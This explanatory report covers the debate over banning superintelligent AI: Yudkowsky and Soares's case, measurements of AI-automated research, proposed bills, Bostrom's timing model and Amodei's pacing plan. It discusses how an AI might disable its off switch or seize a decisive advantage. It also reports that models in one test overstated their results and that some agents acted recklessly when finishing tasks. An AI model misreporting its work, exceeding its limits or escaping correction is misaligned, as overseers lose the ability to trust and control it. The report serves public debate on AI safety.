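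Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* more bluntly calls the book's case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". That is fair, because no superintelligence exists to experiment on, but confident predictions that one would be safe have the same weakness.

### Whether there would be a second try

Engineers usually learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky argues that with superintelligence they would not get the chance. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) illustrates this with the Viking 1 spacecraft. NASA's engineers knew they could not repair the lander once it was on Mars, so they designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could not reach the lander to correct the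 mistake, and nobody ever made contact with it again. An AI that could overpower its developers could likewise disable whatever off switch or retraining procedure they had prepared.

Yudkowsky argues that tests on weaker systems have limited value because a system that cannot take over has no real opportunity to try. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you could trust them with a billion. The system may also change as it improves. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that lessons from an earlier system carry over to a later one only if researchers have a correct theory of how such systems change in between, and this theory would itself be untested.

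Many critics accept that there could be a point of no return. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, places it at the moment when AI systems first gain a decisive strategic advantage over humanity (roughly, when they could take over if they tried), and asks whether such a moment has to come at all. A reader who replied to Yudkowsky's essay thought the disagreement was really about how much of what researchers learn from weaker systems will still hold for stronger ones. The essay gives no way to estimate that.

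Viking 1, an example Yudkowsky himself uses, shows that careful people sometimes succeed on the first try. It was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it landed safely and worked for six years. Yudkowsky replies that NASA understood the physics almost perfectly and still lost other probes, including Mars Observer in the 1990s, three days before it was due to enter orbit. He thinks AI developers understand their systems about as well as medieval alchemists understood chemistry.

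Kraus also complains that the book underestimates what society would do before the critical moment. In its central story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, by the end of its training. Yet its developers do no serious safety testing, governments have no meaningful regulations, and nobody suspects an AI when disasters begin. When researchers proved the hypothesis with AI in November 2026, Kraus was largely right about how alert society would be. Companies were testing their models and publishing their failures, and legislators had two bills pending. But neither bill had become law, and several of the failures had happened during the safety tests themselves.

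### Whether anyone would see the threshold coming

In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows the level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous, so governments cannot let companies approach that level and then stop them. A chimpanzee's brain is built much like a human one but is about a quarter of the size. Someone who examined the two could not have worked out that one species would go to the Moon. AI engineers similarly cannot predict what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it.

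Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about the point at which AI can do all the work of AI research. Progress might then speed up inside a single laboratory without any outward sign. OpenAI's safety policy sets a limit for self-improvement, but one of its tests is whether progress has run at five times the normal rate for several months. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* calculates that if "several" means six, the company would have made roughly three years of ordinary progress before the test was met.

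Measurements from autumn 2026 conflict on how close this is. On 22 November OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the evaluation group METR (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and loss would suggest a slowdown. METR's result is strong evidence of an acceleration, but it does not show how much of the gain came from AI and how much from people or extra chips.

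The research group Epoch AI tested the ability directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them a budget of thousands of dollars for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method.

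Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. If all changes took equal effort, automating the other 12 per cent would make the work only about 14 per cent faster, though AI presumably also helps people do their own share more quickly. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

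AI now contributes to AI research, but the Epoch AI and DeepMind findings suggest that it could not yet do the work alone. The measurements also conflict, which supports the narrower claim that nobody can say how far off the threshold is.

Kraus doubts there is a sharp threshold. If abilities rise smoothly, each generation of models could help make the next one safe, and methods that worked on one would probably work on its slightly stronger successor. Yudkowsky answers that a smooth process can still be too fast to learn from. In May 1940 the German army entered France one battalion at a time, but France had no chance to rebuild its fortifications between the first battalion and the last. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much time separates one generation of AI from the next, and on whether developers would use that time for safety.

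The threshold is unknown and could also be decades away, in which case an early ban would give up large benefits for little gain in safety. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that risk because they think people could lift a ban that came too early but could not recover from one that came too late. *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* makes the same point against the philosopher William MacAskill, who has criticised the book, arguing that hardly anyone could be more than 90 per cent confident in every step of an optimistic plan, which leaves at least one chance in ten of ruin. MacAskill responded that relying on a ban comes closer to staking everything on one measure, and that he would rather pursue many kinds of protection at once.

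### Why stopping 5 per cent saves nobody

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky argues that closing down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the people, because superintelligence would still kill everyone, only slightly later. Most other campaigns can achieve something in proportion to their effort. Preventing one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air.

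He adds that the delay would be shorter than 5 per cent, because the speed of research is not proportional to the number of researchers. If superintelligence is ten years away and the speed of research rises with the square root of the number of researchers, losing 5 per cent of them would delay it by about three months. Even if speed were proportional to their number, the delay would be only about six months.

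The same reasoning applies to companies and their leaders. Yudkowsky thinks that if Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and that if Google gave up AI research, its researchers would take jobs elsewhere. The chip designer Nvidia already has more customers than it can supply, so rivals would buy any chips a closed company no longer needed.

A small delay could still matter if people used it well, for instance to finish negotiating a treaty. Yudkowsky's arithmetic shows only that partial measures are useless as a substitute for a worldwide ban, not as a step towards one. He seems to accept this. When politicians asked him about a national ban on new data centres, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre abroad. He was delighted when they later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules.

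ControlAI opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would build abroad or invest in better algorithms to run in their existing data centres. They also think a country would be disarming itself if it restricted its own computing power while China did not. They want each country to ban superintelligence immediately, because an uncontrollable system threatens the country that builds it. They would limit precursors such as computing power through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

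ControlAI's British draft does not fit this division neatly, since it would outlaw one precursor, automated AI research, whatever other countries did. If the argument is right, neither the British bill nor the American one could prevent catastrophe alone. Sobel accepts in PoliticsHome that his bill may not deliver an international agreement by itself, and presents it as a way to make the government confront the danger.

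### Which exceptions the argument rules out

If nobody can control a superintelligence, armed forces have no use for one. MIRI argues that a country that built one would not "have" it the way it has a missile. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes the same distinction in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, writing that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. A military exception to the ban would therefore endanger the country that used it as much as its enemies. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the competition between states "a race to suicide". The argument does not rule out weaker military AI, which Leahy and Alfour treat as a strategic asset that a country should not give up alone.

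Yudkowsky and Soares oppose even an exception for safety research, in which the world would ban private development but let a single international laboratory work slowly on a safe design. They argue that bringing all the alchemists together would not have helped them turn lead into gold. If the first failure may be final, the laboratory could not learn by building a superintelligence and seeing what happened.

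Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the managers. For decades, the head of such a laboratory would have to refuse thousands of proposals from enthusiastic researchers, and might come to think that the job was to approve research. Chernobyl's operators had attempted their safety test in three earlier years before the 1986 attempt destroyed the reactor. NASA had delayed the space shuttle Challenger's last launch three times. Two disasters are weak evidence for a rule about institutions, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they are less sure about this subject. But the examples do show a real pressure on managers, since each postponement makes the next one more embarrassing.

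Proponents of a total ban argue that a medical exception would fail because nobody knows what level of ability is fatal. A laboratory that wanted better drugs could keep asking for a slightly more capable general system, and each request would look reasonable. This objection is much weaker against a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, since such a program is not on the way to outthinking people at everything. MIRI's proposals would also let people keep using existing, weaker models on monitored chips.

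The ban would also make no exception for companies or democracies with good intentions and careful procedures. If work moves to wherever it is legal, a single exempt country would attract researchers and chips from all the others. Yudkowsky uses Iceland as his example. If data centres were legal only there, companies could still build superintelligence, and it would endanger everyone else just as much.

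### Why some want to ban research and publication too

A ban on large training runs works only while training a dangerous system takes many chips, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that the company's GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and that an equivalent now costs about $73. Some of that saving presumably came from better chips. But if the number of chips needed for today's largest models fell by the same proportion, a run that takes 100,000 chips would eventually take about 170.

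In *Why a research ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that research into more efficient algorithms is as dangerous as new hardware. A single 2017 paper described the design behind today's language models and set off the present boom. Another paper of that kind could make superintelligence possible on ordinary computers, and nobody could withdraw the algorithm once it was published. Governments would then have to impose far more intrusive controls or go without effective ones.

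*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* proposes making it illegal to publish certain AI research or run certain experiments, possibly by extending export controls so that researchers would need a government licence. It also expresses the hope that scientists would come to regard the work as shameful. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to hold off on some genetic experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI researchers would voluntarily do the same while companies pay them so well to continue.

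Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a law against publishing new algorithms would deter 99.9 per cent of people and nearly every company, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. They think the number of people with the necessary skills is probably in the hundreds or low thousands. If it were 3,000, the police would have about three people to find. But they acknowledge that a cautious estimate could be much higher, since the world has tens of millions of software engineers. If 20 million people had the skills, the law would fail to deter about 20,000, some of whom would have AI to help.

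Supporters say the ban must come soon because algorithms keep improving. Persuasion published a warning that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor, and within reach of terrorists. Nobody knows when that might happen, so a government that waited for clearer proof of the danger might find it could no longer enforce a ban. In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a monitoring regime cannot last for ever and that humanity will need some other way out. They suggest research into making adults more intelligent, so that people might eventually be able to solve the control problem.

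### Why Yudkowsky says only law can do it

In 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Critics of the movement argued that such attacks were the natural result of telling people that AI companies might kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in response.

He does not deny that law rests on force. But he argues that people can avoid that force by learning and obeying the rules, whereas nobody can predict or avoid a stranger with a petrol bomb. He wants Altman to face the same law as everyone else, including a new rule against building superintelligence, and to have no other violence to fear.

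Yudkowsky's main argument against private violence is that it would not stop AI development. An attacker can reach one executive, one laboratory or one building, and the work would continue without them. He writes that killing puppies will not cure a child's cancer, however certain the parent is that the child has it. He argues that only a rule that applies everywhere could stop the work, and that only states can make and enforce one. He wants governments to gather the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres under international supervision, along the lines of a draft treaty from MIRI, and to be ready as a last resort to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons.

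He adds that violence harms the cause because the public turns against movements that use it. Several readers disputed this as a general rule. One cited the American revolutionaries and suggested that movements that succeed by force tend to hide or excuse it afterwards. Another, who had reviewed the research on protest, was 80 per cent confident that violent protests do not work but only 40 per cent confident that they backfire. The practical argument against violence still holds even if the historical claim is too strong, since an attack on one company would do nothing to stop research in the others.

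His defence of law depends on people being able to find out in advance what it forbids. The bills do not always meet that standard. ControlAI's draft, for example, never defines the "material stage" that could determine whether an engineer is guilty.

### How much further Stop AI would go

Stop AI also rejects violence and promises to condemn anyone who uses it. It uses protests and civil disobedience, including blockades of AI companies' offices. It hopes to involve 3.5 per cent of the American population and then support similar movements in China and Russia. It takes the 3.5 per cent figure from research on peaceful movements against governments.

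Its written proposal, which appears to date from about 2025, would have governments destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4 and disband any company devoted to making such models. As a first step, governments would destroy any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The American bill would only pause development at that level.

The limit would then fall to 10¹² operations, ten trillion times lower. A single chip like the one described earlier would reach it in a four-hundredth of a second. Stop AI says the lower limit would still permit some specialised tools, but a typical network that learned to read chest X-rays from 100,000 images would exceed it more than a thousand times over. The proposal compares the limit to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. This comparison seems to confuse speed with quantity,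 because Watson could perform about 80 trillion operations per second and would have reached the limit almost at once. Stop AI accepts that removing existing systems too quickly could damage infrastructure, but says this would be better than extinction.

Other demands have little to do with superintelligence. Stop AI would ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and destroy what already exists. It would also let the members of any profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work to protect their jobs. These measures are aimed at fraud, fake pornography, copyright infringement and unemployment, and someone could support or oppose them without a view on extinction.

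By January 2026, Stop AI's social media account was describing the group's aim more narrowly, as a permanent global ban on superintelligence. The written proposal would create a new federal agency to protect Americans from AI and require every member of it to believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

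## The case against any ban

Opponents argue that even if people could lift a premature ban, as Yudkowsky and Soares say, many people whom a more capable AI might have saved would have died by then. They also doubt that waiting would make AI safer, and they think a ban lasting decades would give governments a dangerous degree of control over computing.

### Which benefits need more capable AI

Daniel Castro, president of the American think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), he argues that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower families' costs, and that China would keep developing it whatever Congress did. He accepts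 that advanced AI raises real questions, but he wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He considers the benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst dangers still speculative.

Some of the best evidence for his view comes from medicine. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83 per cent of the time. General physicians were right 22 per cent of the time from memory and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches, according to *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026), a report for the South Korean site inews24. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

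The comparison slightly favors the AI, because hospitals would normally give such hard cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that a simulation cannot show how real patients would fare. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, makes the same criticism of most studies that compare AI with doctors.

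Even if hospital trials confirm the results, they won't show that medicine needs more capable models. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians in the ER* (Angelo, 2026), published in *Fortune*, describes another study, in which researchers tested OpenAI's o1-preview on tasks that included the records of 76 emergency patients. Its answers included the correct diagnosis, or something close to it, about 80 per cent of the time, according to M3 Global Research, and it did better than the clinicians in the study. OpenAI released that model in September 2024, and doctors could still use it under a ban on more capable systems. Such a ban would therefore preserve most of the benefits that Castro calls tangible. The benefits it would prevent are in the future, and are about as speculative as the dangers.

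His objection is stronger against the American bill as introduced, because its ban on precursor traits could outlaw general models that people already use.

Some of the benefits to science do not require a general model. AlphaFold, which won its makers at Google DeepMind a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024, is a specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Most of the proposed bans would still allow such tools.

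Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argues that general AI agents able to do many human jobs would matter far more to health than specialised programs like AlphaFold. He was replying to a reader of his 2026 essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, who had suggested speeding up such programs and slowing general models. Barnett argues that better research alone does not deliver treatments. More spending on medical research in 1925, he writes, would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, because they needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He adds that general agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so if he is right, nobody can have the full benefit of AI without the danger.

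A program that can break into a computer can also find the weakness for the owner to repair. At the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Existing models can therefore do much of this work, but defenders need tools that keep up with the attackers', and a ban that only honest people obeyed would leave defenders with worse ones. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) extends the argument to superintelligence, and holds that only a good superintelligence could protect people from a bad one. This assumes that somebody can build a good one, which supporters of a total ban deny.

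### What a year's delay would cost

The largest benefit that opponents hope for is an end to disease and ageing, and no existing model is close to providing it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about the subject, tries to calculate how long it is worth waiting to build it. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, and who may die during it but will certainly die without treatment.

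A simple version of the calculation assumes that a safe superintelligence would end all death as soon as it existed. StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2026) gives a United Nations projection of about 63.6 million deaths in 2026, and DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) puts the world's population at 8.25 billion. At that rate, 0.77 per cent of the people now alive, or about one in 130, would die during each year of delay. A superintelligence that went wrong could kill all of them. A year's delay would therefore save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.77 percentage points.

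The answer moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that would justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all death, and only people now alive count | 0.77 percentage points |
| AI prevents only one death in ten | 0.08 |
| AI ends all death, but launching it now has an even chance of killing everyone | 0.39 |
| AI ends all death, and 100 billion future people count as much as the living | 0.06 |
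| AI ends all death, and 10²³ future people count as much as the living | about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Delay does less harm in the third row, where the AI is more dangerous, because the people who died while waiting would have had only an even chance of surviving the launch. Slow drug trials hardly change the result. If treatments arrive ten years after the AI does, postponing the AI by a year still postpones the treatments by a year.

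Matthew Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both judgments are arithmetically sound, because a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by nearly eight points to be worthwhile. But he overstates how many people would die during those ten years. He writes that diseases and ageing that AI might have cured would kill nearly a billion people, but at the 2026 rate, about 640 million would die from all causes.

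### Bostrom's model

Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With a superintelligence's medicine, he supposes, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

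This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If the AI's medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure has attracted attention, but it comes from a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom then lets the developers wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

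where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best wait is about nine years. In both cases the launch takes place while there is still almost a 19 per cent chance that it will kill everyone, because from then on more people would die during another year of research than the research would save.

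In the model, a long wait makes sense only when the danger starts high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. The wait is shorter if research is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because it achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

A simplification is much of the reason these waits are so short. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5 per cent a year. The actual rate is less than a third of that, because most deaths come in old age and about half the people now alive are under 31. In his model, some 200 million people die in the first year instead of 64 million. Using the actual death rate in his formula lengthens the best wait for a 20 per cent risk from eight months to about eleven years, or slightly less because the death rate rises as people age.

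The result also depends on how willing people are to gamble with their lives. Bostrom says few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He allows for this by making each extra year worth a little less than the one before. His setting is 0.26, on a scale where zero means that all years count equally. That setting lowers the limit from 97 per cent to about 93 per cent in the simple choice between now and never. A setting of 0.9 would lower it to about 30 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same kind of scale for income, and finds that at settings of 1.5 and 2 a society should accept almost no risk of extinction in return for faster growth.

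Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then, probably, pausing for some months or a few years before putting it to full use, because researchers will learn most about safety once they have the real system to test. He thinks a ban today would impose the delay when it does the least good. He also argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so a government that gives priority to the worst off should be less willing to wait.

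In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never asks whether these people would agree to the operation. The surgical comparison is weakest on informed consent, because a patient can refuse surgery but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence. Häggström suspects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of being killed in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes the risk.

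When readers debated *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom said he was isolating one part of a complicated moral question, and would not call the paper's viewpoint the correct one or endorse it all things considered. One critic expected people would still quote the surgery metaphor as though it settled the matter.

### People who are not yet born

Bostrom came close to the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that far more than 10²³ people could live if humanity spread through space, so that a tiny reduction in extinction risk would outweigh even a very long delay. The last row of the table gives the result for a single year. His 2026 paper deliberately leaves out future generations, which he says he may consider in later work.

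Matthew Barnett rejects the earlier argument because he thinks nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, when experts cannot agree what a housing law will do over 20 years. He also argues that an asteroid could leave the Earth lifeless, whereas an AI that killed everyone would still exist and might itself build a civilisation and spread through space. He would consider this a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but not the loss of the whole future.

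The first reason is a fair objection to a number like 10²³. It is less persuasive about the next few centuries, since extinction would plainly prevent people from being born in them. At the current birth rate, 100 billion people would be born in about 750 years, and counting them is enough to lower the break-even point to 0.06 percentage points. Barnett's second reason will persuade only people who value a civilisation of machines as highly as one that includes their own descendants.

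Concern for future people does not automatically favour delay. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so waiting for it prolongs exposure to them. On this view, delay makes sense if the risk from AI is large compared with the others. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that an engineered pandemic destroys humanity's future at about one in 30 over a century, or 0.03 per cent a year. If that were the only other danger, someone who cared mainly about future generations should support another year's delay as long as it reduced the risk from AI by more than 0.03 percentage points.

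Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the same two kinds of danger and shows that it could easily be rational for humanity to accept a few per cent of risk from AI. Selfish people who wanted to survive would accept more, so the people in charge of AI companies have a reason to move faster than would be best for everyone else.

### Whether waiting makes AI safer

All these calculations are based on the assumption that a delay reduces the risk. Matthew Barnett thinks it would barely do so. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because millions of people used them and engineers corrected the faults that appeared. By this reasoning, a ban would interrupt the process that makes AI safe.

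The AI researcher Nora Belrose had made a similar case in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argues that safety researchers need powerful models to experiment on, and thinks they had a poor record before 2020, when they had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. She concedes that some good work would get done during a pause, but expects plausible theories to become orthodoxy with no experiments to refute them.

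She also warns of a sudden jump when the ban ends. If chip performance per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after 20. Developers could then build far more capable systems almost at once, with little time to learn from intermediate ones. The danger is real for a ban that covers only training and ends on a fixed date. A ban that also restricted chips, or that governments relaxed step by step, would reduce it.

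Yudkowsky responds to the comparison with aeroplanes by saying that after an air crash, investigators are still alive to study it. The behaviour of existing models has also weakened Barnett's case. In January 2026 he wrote that they appeared ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of their interactions with users, and that he saw no evidence that they were only pretending. The break-ins of the following months show that agents that behave well in conversation can act recklessly when they have a task to finish, though not that the models were pretending. Barnett's defenders can reply that companies discovered this recklessness by running the agents.

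*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that delay has drawbacks for people alive today, but argues that a wiser civilisation would still restrain itself a good deal as AI became more powerful. It sees the difficulty in how real governments would do this.

### Surveillance and the power of the state

Belrose thinks a worldwide ban is unlikely but would do more harm than good if it succeeded, because the global authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett set out the reasoning behind this fear in 2023. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban made chips eleven times as expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the effect in about a decade. Algorithms improve as well, and computer vision researchers had found that the computing needed for a given result halved about every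 nine months. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10,000 in ten years.

Inspectors can watch a few hundred large data centres without troubling anybody else, but they could not watch everyone with $10,000 that way. The limits on publishing algorithms that Yudkowsky and Soares want would also restrict what most democracies treat as free speech. Bostrom described the extreme case in a 2019 essay about cheap technologies that could destroy civilisation. In his example, every citizen wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that computers monitor in real time, and officers can send a drone to investigate anything suspicious. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a working pause would require "systematic surveillance and control" of computing and communications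 worldwide.

Such a system would also concentrate power. Its officials would know who owned every powerful computer and could decide who was allowed to use one. Bostrom warns that if governments exempted their own security projects, AI work would move into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk that somebody would use AI to stage a coup. ControlAI's draft would bind the state too, although the Home Secretary would be enforcing the law against her own colleagues. Power could also become concentrated without a ban, because a company or government that controlled a superintelligence would have more power than any inspectorate.

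Supporters of controls reply that the world has restricted nuclear weapons without creating a world tyranny. Only nine countries have them, far fewer than could have built them, and international inspectors visit reactors and enrichment plants without spying on ordinary citizens. Regulation also nearly stopped the construction of nuclear power stations in the United States for several decades, and Americans kept their other freedoms. Governments have restricted human cloning through ordinary regulation too.

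Opponents answer that software is harder to police than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large plant to produce, while a trained model is a file that anyone can copy and an algorithm is an idea. The nuclear comparison still holds up fairly well, because frontier training runs need buildings full of scarce chips, but it would weaken as the necessary computing got cheaper. A ban would probably slow that fall in cost by driving money and talented people out of the field, but nobody knows by how much.

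People might also abandon a ban before they submitted to a police state. Barnett accepts this, but says a ban that collapses has also failed. He would prefer a global police state to an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but does not think the evidence shows that one is. Belrose has put the risk of catastrophe from a failure to control AI at 1 or 2 per cent, so she considers tyranny the greater danger. Someone who shares the estimates of MIRI's leaders, which are above 90 per cent, would conclude the opposite.

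In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI's Peter Barnett recommends that governments prepare now, while they can still build the ability to restrain AI later at a relatively small cost. Opponents fear that temporary powers to restrain AI would become permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government suspended the country's oldest nuclear reactors for three months. Most of them never restarted, and Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023.

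## The case for slowing AI under rules instead of banning it

Many people who think frontier AI is dangerous still oppose a total ban. Some would forbid superintelligence only until scientists agree that it is safe. Others, including the heads of leading AI companies, would slow development and put inspectors inside the laboratories. They share some of Yudkowsky and Soares's fears, but most think people can learn to control very capable AI if they have more time and use that time well.

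### A prohibition that could end

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can develop it safely and control it, and there is "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, who had also signed the 2023 letter, said in a comment that Hardin published with the statement that the proposal "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a demand for adequate safety measures in a technology that, according to its own developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

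Medicines law is similar. A company cannot sell a new drug until it has satisfied regulators that the drug is safe and works, and this is not considered a ban on drugs. But the company may make the drug and test it on volunteers first, whereas the statement would forbid development itself. Scientists would have to reach their consensus from theory and from experiments on weaker systems, and Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from weaker systems will hold for stronger ones.

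The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there is a consensus. If consensus means agreement among nearly all AI researchers, a few dozen dissenters could keep the prohibition in force for decades. If a government appoints a panel, the choice of members could decide the result. Under the second condition, even a perfectly safe superintelligence would stay illegal if the public did not want it. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that none of the developers had asked humanity whether it agreed to what they were doing.

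MIRI does not want a permanent ban either, but it wants to halt large training runs now. The statement would forbid only superintelligence, so companies could keep training larger models until they reached it. Anyone who thinks nobody can tell in advance when AI will reach that threshold will find the statement too weak.

### The employees who asked for a brake

By the summer of 2026, people inside AI companies were asking for a way to slow down. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company said its Claude models now wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

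On 28 July employees of the frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was one of them. The letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

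OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would need to control the pace, and it offered to help the government and other laboratories prepare.

The companies wanted the government involved because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind the rest. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

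### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on common limits, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

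A second essay at the end of November outlined a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them roughly as follows:

1. *Risk assessments.* A company would assess the dangers whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
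2. *Outside testing.* Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine each model, and could block its training as well as its release.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Outsiders would work inside the laboratory with about as much access as an employee, as supervisors do in some banks.
4. *A waiting period.* For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
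5. *Capability thresholds.* A company could not train or deploy a more capable model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The power to block training makes this approach stricter than the word "pacing" suggests, because an agency that rejected every new model would in effect impose a ban. Under Amodei's second rule, however, work would go ahead unless the agency stopped it, whereas a prohibition would stop it by default.

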